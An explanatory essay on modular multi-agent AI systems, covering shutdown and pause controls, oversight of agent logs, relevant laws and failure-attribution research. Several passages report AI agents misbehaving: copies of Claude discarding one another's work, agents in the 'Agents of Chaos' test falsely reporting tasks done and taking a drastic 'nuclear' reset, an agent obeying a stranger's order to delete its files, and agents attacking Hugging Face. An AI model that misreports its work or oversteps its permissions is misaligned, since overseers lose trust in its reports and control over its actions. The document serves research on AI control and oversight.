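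Each reviewer saw only the proposed change, with none of the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer found that a new piece of code, which had compiled without errors or warnings, would release memory that another part of the program was still using, and that the other part would then release it again.

About two minutes into the full run, the copies of Claude began to interfere with one another because they were working on shared files. One copy ran a command that set aside unfinished changes, another brought changes back, and then a further command discarded uncommitted work. Giving every copy its own set of files would have filled the disk, so Sumner had Claude add an instruction to the workflow forbidding those commands. Sumner later split the work across four separate sets of files, with 16 copies on each.

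The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the main translation took about two days. None of the translated code compiled, and Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. In July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. His check confirms that Anthropic released the new version, but doesn't show whether it has fewer faults than the old one.

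The port supports Drexler on the division of labour. Sumner chose the roles and could say what each one was for. But the writer, the reviewers and the copy that made corrections were all Claude, so none of them was narrow in ability. The task was also especially easy to divide. Earlier programmers had already split Bun into files, Sumner asked for a close translation with the same structure, and a test suite with a million checks defined success. Ngo's essay had no existing structure to follow and no test to define success.

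Hanson's lumps therefore turned out to be large in their range of skills, because it was efficient to put many skills into one model. But it was still efficient to divide a big job among many copies of that model, so the lumps were small in the share of work each did.

### How far one model can go

Tomašev and colleagues based the patchwork AGI hypothesis partly on the weaknesses of single models. A model could reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. Most models also had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. A 50 per cent time horizon of three hours means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert three hours.

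METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, more than five times the limit that Tomašev and colleagues cited. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the exact value is unknown.

The figure describes one model working on its own, not a team of specialists. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs most models in the same scaffold, about eight times on each task. It then fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human completion time t. One can write the curve as

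p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where H is the 50 per cent horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that β is 1 and H is 16 hours. The model would then complete only 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, which is a high failure rate for work that nobody checks.

The same numbers help show why dividing work among copies of a capable model can improve results. If a 16-hour task splits into four four-hour pieces, the chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent for the undivided task. But if a reviewer catches every failure and the model gets one more attempt at each piece, the chance of overall success is about 85 per cent. Real reviewers miss some failures, and copies of one model may fail on the same piece twice, so the gain would be smaller in practice. The benefit comes from being able to check each piece, and it doesn't depend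 on the parts having different abilities.

The longer horizon weakens the patchwork hypothesis but doesn't refute it. METR's tasks come from software, so they are weak evidence of whether a model's skills in other fields are still uneven. The argument from cost also still holds, because most businesses would have no reason to pay for the most capable model to sort their invoices. But patchwork AGI requires that none of the agents be general on its own. The more a single model can do, the more likely one model will become general before a network of limited agents does.

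A network of agents would still matter in that case, but the agents would be general. Tomašev and colleagues say that individual AGI systems may need similar governance if they interact. Their market rules could still apply, but overseers would have less reason to rely on each agent being limited.

### Narrow ability and narrow permission

A module can be narrow because it lacks other abilities, because software around it blocks other actions, or because it is prompted to stick to one job, and these limits fail in different ways.

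| Limit | What keeps it in place | What a faulty module could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The module never learned to do anything else | Perform its one task badly |
| Permission | Software outside the module refuses other actions | Misuse anything it has permission to reach |
| Prompt | The module follows its instructions | Anything its abilities and permissions allow |

Sumner used a prompt to stop the copies of Claude from discarding one another's work. This worked well enough to finish the job, but any copy that ignored the instruction could have run the command again. If he had withdrawn permission to run it, the computer would have blocked the command whatever the copy decided.

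Permissions can still partly limit what a module does when it contains a general model. If the bank's parsing module has no web access, it cannot send a filing to a stranger. But it can write a misleading note to the orchestrator, which a simple program for extracting figures could not. The people who set permissions therefore have to consider everything a general model might do with its access, including actions unrelated to its job.

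Withholding information also still helps. Sumner's reviewers never saw the writer's excuses, so they could not adopt them. This protection is weaker with a general model because its background knowledge lets it infer more of what it was not given.

A fresh copy of the model can still review a draft somewhat independently because it did not write the draft, but it was trained on the same data as the copy that did and may overlook the same things. Developers can also still replace parts by changing a prompt or using a different model for one role. But if they update the model that all the roles share, they change every module at once and have to test the whole system again.

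Drexler's idea of watching for suspicious requests is weakened more, because a general model may already contain the chemistry of nerve poisons and would not need to request it from another service.

Local stops are still possible, because an operator can end a process whatever the model inside it knows. But they remove less from the system than they would if its parts were narrow. If the bank halts its only chess engine, the system can no longer play chess at that level. If it halts one copy of a general model, the orchestrator can give the same work to another copy, unless the wrapper also withdraws permission for that work.

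## How would pause and shutdown controls work?

Stopping a modular system takes more than ending a module's process, because orders the module has already sent may still be carried out. Someone also has to withdraw the module's permissions, find the work it passed on and bring whatever it was controlling to a safe state. Engineers have good methods for most of this when one organisation controls every module, but the methods are weaker when the modules belong to several firms, and few laws specify who may order a stop.

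### From the first warning to the restart

Suppose module D, which the bank now allows to trade, starts placing the same order to buy shares repeatedly. The wrapper has to detect this before anyone can act on it. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends sending agents' requests through a gateway, a checkpoint that can inspect each one. The gateway can check for a sudden rise in the number of requests, an unusually large transfer of data or repeated attempts to do something forbidden.

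D's repeated orders would be easy to catch this way. Gradual drift is harder to catch because each step looks reasonable. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened. For a module that takes two actions a second, that is about two seconds of warning.

An overseer then has to decide whether to act. D might just be splitting one large purchase into many small orders, as traders often do to avoid moving the price. Even a clear rule does not guarantee that people will act. Pilots are required to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3 per cent of the time, according to a figure Perez cites.

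If she decides to stop D, she should withdraw its permissions before she ends its processes. Many computing platforms automatically restart a process when it ends, so a new copy of D could otherwise appear with the same access to the bank's trading account. Perez also points out that a model's output becomes an action only when another program carries it out. The model inside D can only request a purchase, and a program that holds the account's credentials (the digital keys needed to use it) places the order. Once the wrapper cancels those credentials, D can't buy anything through that account, even if it resists being stopped and keeps sending requests.

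The wrapper then ends D's processes and looks for work that D delegated. It can find this work if every task carries a label that identifies the task that created it. Starting from D, the wrapper follows the labels to each subtask, including any purchase that D scheduled for the next morning. It must block new delegation before it starts this search, or new subtasks may appear faster than it can process them.

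Existing pause controls often fail to stop parallel work. Researchers tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found that none reliably held back every action during a pause or after a cancellation. In a common failure, one branch of the work waited for a person's approval while a parallel branch went ahead with an action. A single gateway can close this gap if every action has to pass through it.

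The overseer still has to bring the bank's holdings to a safe state and check the result. She has to compare the wrapper's log with the exchange's own records, because the exchange may still be processing orders D sent before it stopped. She also needs to know why D went wrong before she lets it resume. If a corrupted figure in D's memory caused the repeated orders, restarting D from the saved state would cause them again. A cautious restart would let D read market data at first, then place small orders, and only later regain its full permissions.

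### Permissions that run out

In the procedure above, D keeps its permissions until the wrapper takes them away, so a wrapper that had crashed could not stop D. In a fail-safe design, each permission expires after a short time, say 30 seconds, unless the wrapper renews it with a regular signal called a heartbeat. If the wrapper crashes or someone cuts its network connection, the heartbeats stop and D's permissions expire.

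Sherlock recommends a slower version of the same idea, in which cloud services issue credentials that expire after a set time, so that agents do not keep working indefinitely. Process plants often apply the principle to machinery. Perez describes safety systems in which a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards a safe state.

The trading system has to enforce the deadline, because D might ignore it. Modules can also send the wrapper heartbeats, which are regular signals that they are still running. Heartbeats help the wrapper detect crashes, but they are poor evidence that a module is working properly, since D could send them on time while buying the wrong shares.

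Short deadlines stop a module sooner but cause more accidental stops. Suppose the wrapper renews the permissions of 200 modules every 10 seconds, which makes about 1.7 million renewals a day, and one renewal in 1,000 fails by chance. If a single failure cost a module its permissions, the system would suffer about 1,700 accidental stops a day. If a module lost them only after k failures in a row, and the failures were independent, the expected number of accidental stops a day would be roughly

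1,728,000 × 0.001^k

With k = 3, the permissions last 30 seconds and an accidental stop happens about once every 19 months. But failures often have a common cause. If the network went down for a minute, all 200 modules would lose their permissions together, whatever they were doing.

### How much happens before a stop takes effect

Suppose each of the 200 modules takes two actions a second. The wrapper needs 20 seconds to detect a fault, the overseer needs 40 seconds to decide, and the permissions take up to 30 seconds to expire. The number of further actions could then reach

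modules × actions per second × delay = 200 × 2 × (20 + 40 + 30) = 36,000

These figures are illustrative, and many of the actions might be harmless. If the gateway can refuse requests as soon as the overseer decides to stop the system, the last 30 seconds are eliminated and the number of actions falls to 24,000. A faster switch could not prevent those 24,000 because they all happen before she uses the stop control.

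A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that restricts a system when some measurement crosses a limit, so it can act before the overseer decides what to do. Circuit breakers can be tiered, with mild restrictions applied before severe ones. For example, the gateway could limit each module to one action every 10 seconds as soon as it detects a fault, and leave the decision about a full stop to the overseer.

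| Arrangement | Further actions |
|---|---|
| The overseer decides, then permissions expire | Up to 36,000 |
| The overseer decides, then the gateway withdraws permissions at once | 24,000 |
| The gateway slows every module on detection, and withdraws permissions when the overseer decides | 8,800 |
| The gateway withdraws permissions on detection | 8,000 |

The slowdown prevents almost as many actions as an automatic full stop and does much less damage if the alarm is false. This assumes the actions matter about equally. If the danger lies in one very large payment, slowing the modules helps little, and the breaker should hold large payments instead.

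According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is that the relevant activity should pause unless staff establish, within 30 minutes of being paged, that the alert is false. This is a good default, because an unanswered alert leads to a pause. But half an hour is a long time for software, since the 200 modules would take 720,000 actions in that time if they kept running at full speed.

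Later tiers should also work when earlier ones have failed. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) uses nuclear power stations as a model. When detectors register a rise in neutrons, they release rods that drop into the reactor to absorb them. If the rods don't stop the reaction, the plant pumps in water, which also absorbs neutrons. In a modular AI system, if a slowdown and a full stop relied on the same gateway, both would fail if the gateway failed, so the last tier should use something else, such as cutting the network connection.

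Turchin expects any such containment to fail eventually, and therefore wants people to limit how often they use a very capable system at all. If each use has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, 1,000 uses have about a 90 per cent chance of passing without one:

(1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

That might suit a system that answers occasional questions. If every module action carried the same risk, the 200 modules would use up the allowance in two and a half seconds.

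### When stopping does harm

A fast stop can cause harm if it interrupts work that is safe only when finished. Perez contrasts an escalator, which a bystander can usually stop without making things worse, with a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. An abrupt halt may release them, so operators have to shut the plant down in a fixed order.

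Halting an agent may not cancel a payment it has already instructed another system to make, as Gulf News points out. Staff have to find out whether the payment is complete, or pending and still possible to stop. If the module halted after sending the payment but before recording it, it may pay again when restarted. One remedy is to give each payment a unique number and have the receiving system reject any number it has already received.

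A half-finished migration is harder to repair. Suppose a module is moving a million customer records from an old database to a new one, and the overseer halts it after 600,000. If the bank's other modules have already switched to the new database, they will have no records for 400,000 customers. If they switch back, they will miss any changes staff have made in the new one. In a safer design, the other modules keep using the old database until the last record has moved. The migration also runs in small batches, each treated as a transaction, so either all of a batch's changes take effect or none do. The wrapper can then stop the migration between batches.

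Shutting down a moving machine cannot always wait for a convenient moment, but cutting control immediately can be dangerous. A robot that loses power while carrying a load may fall over, and a car that stops in its lane may block a motorway, so a controller has to keep running until the machine can safely be left uncontrolled.

### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers developed the Simplex design for situations like this. A complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better. A much simpler controller, whose behaviour engineers can check thoroughly, stands ready to replace it, and a monitor decides when to switch. The monitor must act while the simple controller can still cope. Let R be the set of situations from which the simple controller can reach a safe state, and let δ be the time until the monitor's next check. The complex controller may stay in charge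 only if

every situation the machine could reach within δ lies in R

Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres a second towards the edge of a loading platform, the monitor checks it every half second, and it can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If the monitor waits for one more check, the robot will need

(2 × 0.5) + 2² / (2 × 2) = 2 metres

to stop. The monitor must therefore hand over control before the robot comes within 2 metres of the edge. At twice the speed, it would have to do so 6 metres away.

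In an online forum, a supporter of layered AI systems applied a similar idea to a robot that escapes from a paperclip factory. The robot was trained only indoors. When its cameras show an outdoor scene unlike its training data, it passes control to a second neural network, trained only to stop the robot in the shortest possible distance without letting it fall over. The robot halts a few feet from the exit. The writer compared this to a self-driving car in which a small controller applies the brakes if messages from the main system stop arriving, become corrupted or indicate low confidence.

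The example is a good argument for narrow modules, because the system that halts the robot needs no other ability. But this safeguard works only if the robot recognises that it is somewhere unfamiliar, and a robot can also do damage in a factory it knows well. The halting network also needs training outdoors. If it has never had to stop the robot on wet grass or a slope, control has only passed from one system that is not prepared for the conditions to another. A neural network is also much harder to check than the simple controller in a typical Simplex design.

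In the bank's system, the simple controller could be a short program that can only cancel orders and reduce the bank's holdings. When the wrapper stopped D, it would give this program control of the trading account. The program would be far easier to check than D because it could not take on new risks. However, selling quickly in a falling market could still turn a possible loss into a real one, so the bank would have to decide in advance which holdings it could safely leave overnight. For other work, such as negotiating a contract, there may be no simple program that could take over, and the best fallback may be a person.

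Even a simple controller needs protection from tampering. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software built to reprogram the controllers that should have brought the plant to a safe state.

### Who can order a stop when several firms supply the modules?

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agentic system: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors those servers run on, and the power supply. Different firms often control them. If the bank rents D's model from an AI company, that company can stop the model from answering, but the bank's program may still carry out requests it has already received. If the bank shuts down its program instead, the model remains available to everyone else. Cutting the power can destroy the logs that staff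 need to work out what happened, and it does not cancel orders already sent.

The bank could solve part of the problem with contracts that require each supplier to halt the bank's work on request, pass the request to any subcontractor and confirm when the work has ended. The request would have to name a particular task, because the search company cannot shut down B for all its customers whenever one of them asks.

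Suppliers would also have to check who sent a stop command. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrator rights because a stranger using the owner's display name told it to. If stop commands are easy to forge, anyone can use them to disrupt a business.

The person who notices the danger may not have the power to act. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A similar rule would suit the bank's suppliers, with an engineer at the parsing company able to recommend a pause and the bank's overseer able to order it.

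Governments can intervene too, but the effect may be much broader than they intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It trained a classifier to block the way around its safeguards that had worried the government, then restored access in stages over less than three weeks. The order relied on export controls because no American AI law lets the government halt a running system.

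### What laws and guidance require

Such powers are rare elsewhere too. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. Only the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam had provisions aimed at a system in operation. Vietnam's law lets state agencies require a temporary suspension. South Korea's lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole central government would work in an emergency.

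The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". A button that only ended D's processes between two trades would not meet that standard. The provider has to build the control, and the deployer must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think there is a serious risk. National authorities can take a system off the market, but they may not press the stop button themselves. Perez also criticises the Act for leaving open what evidence justifies a stop and when the system may resume. These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).

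British guidance comes closer to what a modular system needs, but it is voluntary. According to Gulf News, the National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that organisations may also need to restrict its network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. The centre also recommends giving agents access only to what their tasks require and watching for attempts to gain more.

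Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a serious incident, such as when an AI system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction or its unintended conduct kills at least ten people. The company would have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the government would then verify. An appeal would not suspend the order, and a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

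The bill also addresses unsafe stops. Before setting the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

The thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act suit large models better than collections of small ones. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and companies that offer them to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Fifty cheap specialist modules could therefore fall outside it, even if together they were more capable than a single expensive model, unless the Secretary changed the definitions in an annual review. If all fifty relied on one large model, the bill would cover the company that supplied it, but not normally the bank, which controls access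 to the trading account.

By early October 2026 the bill had got no further than a House subcommittee. IT Brew mentions a separate Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button".

California has also started work on a shutdown requirement but has not yet imposed one. According to Financial Express, Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 calls for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most advanced models and for continuing independent checks that they work. His office named four expert advisers five days later.

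### What was missing in past incidents

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near harm. Two language models from rival companies independently classified 1,400 incidents under fixed rules, and Perez settled their disagreements. He then excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

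In 972 of these cases, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from an automatic technical control. The rest came from institutions, for example when a company withdrew a product or a court issued an order.

In 340 of the 972 incidents that make up the 80 per cent, a stop was available and nobody used it, although Financial Express described all 972 as having no usable stop. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but somebody lacked the legal authority or the technical means to carry it out. The newspaper correctly reported that legal authority was usually what was missing, but not that for agentic systems it was usually the technical means.

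| Kind of system | Authority was missing | Technical means were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

The total in the last row depends heavily on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal problems. The row for agentic systems matters more for modular AI, but it rests on few cases. Of the 30 agentic incidents that lacked the technical means for a stop, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. The two language models gave the same answer on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent of incidents. The database collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses many cases in which a stop worked. The study is therefore weak evidence about networks of software modules, but it does not support the idea that agents already have good stop controls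 and lack only a law to make people use them.

### Practising a stop

An organisation can test its own controls more directly with the stand-down drills that Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for. Staff tell an agent to stop, then check that it has lost its access and is no longer doing anything. They should also run the drill while agents are working together, because tests of single agents can miss what agents do as a team, as OpenAI found when its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

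The bank could run such a drill with a practice trading account. It would halt D between two linked orders, with one supplier's confirmation missing and several subtasks under way. Staff would measure how long each stage took and count the orders still open. They would also check the exchange's records for orders D sent after the gateway had withdrawn its permissions. Any such order would mean that D could reach the exchange without going through the gateway.

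## Can overseers see more when the work is divided?

A stop control is of little use to an overseer who doesn't know something is wrong. Advocates of modular systems expect dividing the work to help her notice problems, because modules have to communicate and a wrapper that carries their messages can record them. A single model could do the same work but leave little record of the intermediate steps.

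The argument works best in a case like the bank's financial report. A company's revenue has fallen from $500 million to $470 million, but the bank's clients read that it rose by 6 per cent. The overseer works backwards through the log. A's summary matches D's analysis. D's arithmetic is correct for the figures it received, which show a rise from $470 million to $500 million. B found the right filing, which contains the true figures, so C must have swapped two columns. The overseer needed only a few comparisons to find the module to repair.

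Each module's limits also narrow her search. C cannot reach the web, so if it made an error, the cause is the filing, its instructions or C itself.

The bank could have caught the error earlier by checking each module's output, but only with the right check. In a balance sheet, assets equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity, and a short program can test whether C's figures do. Swapped columns would pass this test, because each year's figures still balance. A comparison with last year's report would expose the swap, but C can't make it if the bank has denied it access to the archive. Withholding information from a module makes it easier to rule out as the cause of a problem, but less able to detect its own mistakes.

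### What a message leaves out

C's mistake was easy to find because it was visible in what C sent. If D had instead left the company's worst year out of its calculation, its message would have looked normal, and the overseer would have needed D's code and instructions to find the cause.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this missing material matters. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and recorded each component's inputs and outputs. AI judges then tried to name the component at fault and the step at which the failure became inevitable. A judge that could search the full record named the right component in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to about 54 and 17 per cent. They also examined 184 failures from an earlier collection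 that recorded only outputs, and concluded that developers could not reliably trace at least 21 per cent of them.

A log of messages records some of the inputs, because one module's output is often another's input. It leaves out each module's standing instructions, its settings and the results its tools returned. The bank can store all of these for the modules it runs, but it may not get them for modules that other companies run.

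Modules may also stop sending each other text. Drexler expects them to exchange internal numerical representations instead, and the overseer would then need a tool that looks for particular information in the numbers.

Such tools exist in a simple form. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had small open models read logs of failed runs and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal numbers. When asked to name the faulty step in short logs, the largest Qwen model in the study was right at most 14 per cent of the time. A probe on the same model's numbers was right 48 per cent of the time. The gap probably overstates how much information the model's answers left out, because the probe had learned from labelled examples of faulty steps, which the model didn't have when it answered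 directly. A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect. The overseer could train one to find clients' names in what C sends to D, but it would miss anything she hadn't thought to look for.

The bank can avoid the problem by allowing C to send only a table with fixed fields, but the table may have no place for a warning that the company changed its accounting method halfway through the year.

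### Reports that do not match the facts

A message in plain English can be false. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 test of AI agents that had their own email accounts, chat access, files and permission to run commands. Twenty researchers used the agents over two weeks, often trying to make them fail. In several of the eleven cases the team wrote up, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not.

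In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the related email. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested other solutions, including one it called "nuclear". After she approved that one twice, the agent reset its local email program and reported that the reset was complete. This cut off its own access to the mail, without any reliable check that the secret was gone.

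The study shows that false reports of this kind happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for failures, and they let untrusted people contact the agents directly, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. The agents also had far more freedom than a cautious bank would allow.

Each of these agents could have made the same false report while working alone, so division did not cause the problem. But division does give the wrapper a convenient place to check for false reports. If B reports that it has downloaded all four quarterly filings, the wrapper can count the files before it passes the message to C. Without that check, C may treat the report as fact and pass the error on. The wrapper can only check claims that leave independent evidence, though, and it has none to check when D writes that sales fell because a competitor cut its prices.

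### How well can anyone trace a fault?

The earlier collection of 184 failures, which many later studies use under the name Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The failures occurred in 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems for particular questions, and people designed the other, Magentic-One, which has five agents.

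A failed run often contains several mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues defined a decisive one. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ be the actual run, and let τ^(i,t) be the run that would follow if agent i had acted correctly at step t. The agent's mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. C's swapped columns qualify, because a correct table would have led to a correct report. Three experts read the logs and used their judgement to apply the definition. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first answers.

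Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once worked best for naming the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. Going step by step worked best for finding the step, at 14.2 per cent. Random guesses would have averaged about 21 and 12 per cent, so GPT-4o was moderately useful for identifying the agent but almost useless for finding the step. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy on the step was close to zero.

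The answers were more useful when combined across many failures. For the Magentic-One failures, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause. A developer who only wants to know which module to improve first could rely on that result.

Newer models do much better. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra found the faulty step in 52.4 per cent of the short logs, and Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3 per cent of the longer ones. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1 per cent of the longer logs. The two figures for the longer logs are less certain, because all the percentages for those logs are consistent with a sample of only 28, and the logs averaged only 29 steps.

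Other researchers have changed how the judge reads the log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, a browsing agent retrieved film rankings at step 12, an assistant overlooked *Demon Slayer* when it compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reported five shared films instead of six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. It reports a gain of about 4 percentage points over the previous best results for identifying the faulty step.

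These gains shrink when the logs are long. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failures in which the decisive error typically came 48 steps before the end. The best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2 per cent of them, and the paper's own method found it in nearly twice as many. These tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, and a stronger model might do better.

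| Study | Failures | Right agent or component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2025), best averages | 184, outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, best model | The same 184 as in the first row | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *LongRCA Bench*, own method | 1,140 long runs | 51.1% | 24.1% |

DeFA scored higher still on runs from a newer collection called Who&When Pro, with 85.4 per cent for identifying the agent at fault and 80.3 per cent for identifying the faulty step. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, injected one error into each and kept the runs that then failed. This method identifies the cause with more certainty than an expert's judgement can, but it can leave clues to where the error is.

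In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found such clues in two of the collection's eight text systems. A simple classifier that scored each step's words separately, and so could not compare steps, found the faulty step in 100 per cent of runs from one system and 95 per cent from the other. Judges they trained on the first system scored almost perfectly, but lost between 31 and 99 points when extra reasoning appeared after the error. DeFA may not have used these clues, but its result on the original 184 failures is a safer guide to what the bank could expect.

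Even that result makes the overseer's position look better than it is, because the judges knew that the run had failed. Some also had the correct answer to the original question. When Chen and colleagues withheld it, accuracy on the step fell from 30.3 to 26.1 per cent. The bank's overseer starts with a fluent report that may be wrong, and a test in which judges already know about the failure cannot measure how often she would notice one.

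### More records than anyone can read

The three experts who labelled the original 184 failures spent 84 hours on them, or about 27 minutes per failure. At that rate, an overseer who wanted to examine 100 of the bank's reports a day would need about 46 hours of staff time daily. She will have to let AI systems do most of the reading, and they can misread a log too.

Dividing work among agents makes the record of it harder to read. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) points out that steps from one line of work end up scattered among steps from others, and that agents repeat and paraphrase what they receive. For example, a figure that C extracted may appear in D's calculation, D's message and A's summary, with slightly different wording each time.

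To find a fault, the CoLFA method starts from the final answer and follows the handoffs backwards. It gives the judge a short overview of the run and details of only the linked steps, and it replaces repeated passages with references to where they first appeared. In four comparisons it was slightly more accurate than the best rival and used 66 to 90 per cent less text. Much of the text that the rival methods processed evidently didn't help find the fault.

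The bank should still keep the full log. CoLFA can discard so much of it because it starts from a known bad result. An investigator who later suspects that B leaked information in its search requests would need to see steps that had no effect on the report.

### When several modules share the blame

Tracing a fault to one part assumes that one part was at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by asking three experts to mark every step that helped cause the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task, such as whether they should have searched the web before writing any code.

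According to In and colleagues, earlier tests made AI judges look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. This is a fair criticism, and ranking steps by how many reviewers blame them, as they suggest, would give a developer a sensible order for repairs. The ranking doesn't help much when a client wants to know who caused her loss.

Which module is blamed can also depend on how a fault is defined. Suppose the bank adds a module E only to compare C's table with the filing, and E misses the swapped columns. Under the 2025 definition, C is responsible, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have saved the report. Chen and colleagues would blame E, because the run could still have recovered until E missed the swap. The bank needs to repair both modules. It should also watch whether the people who maintain C become less careful once they know E will check their work.

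Sometimes every module works as designed and the report is still wrong. C's specification may put the latest year first, while D's treats the first column as the earlier year. The fault is in the interface between them, which the bank may never have put anyone in charge of.

Xu and Gao examined Aegis, a test in which a judge has to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. On a lenient measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 per cent, and a rule that always named every agent scored 49.2. Blaming every agent does little to help an overseer find the faulty ones. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right agents in only 20.7 per cent of cases. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a test that also requires an exact answer, in which researchers inject faults into a clinical rehabilitation system and an algorithmic trading system. This test is closer to the bank's situation than questions about films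 are.

Tomašev and colleagues describe the wider difficulty as a "problem of many hands", in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that it becomes hard to hold any of them accountable. For the bank's report, these parties include the company that supplied C, the people who wrote the specifications and the analyst who approved the final text. The bank can use a log to see what each of them contributed, but not to settle who should compensate the client. It can decide this beforehand by making a named person responsible for each module, each interface and the report as a whole. Responsibility for the whole report matters most, because without it every other owner could truthfully say that her part had met its specification.

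### Would a single model be harder to see into?

If a single general model produced the whole report, the bank could still log every search it made, every file it opened and every program it ran. The bank could also tell the model to write out the table of figures before starting the analysis, and then check that table as it would check C's. Much of the benefit so far credited to separate modules comes from checkpoints, which a single model can have too.

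The only direct comparison, from a study by Chen and colleagues, also gives no sign that separate agents made faults much easier to find. They studied two teams of agents and a single programming agent, SWE-agent, treating functions such as planning and tool use as its components. Their judge named the right component in 63.6 per cent of SWE-agent's failures and the right step in 29.6 per cent, compared with about 67 and 31 per cent for each team. This is weak evidence, because SWE-agent contributed only 44 failures and did different tasks from the teams.

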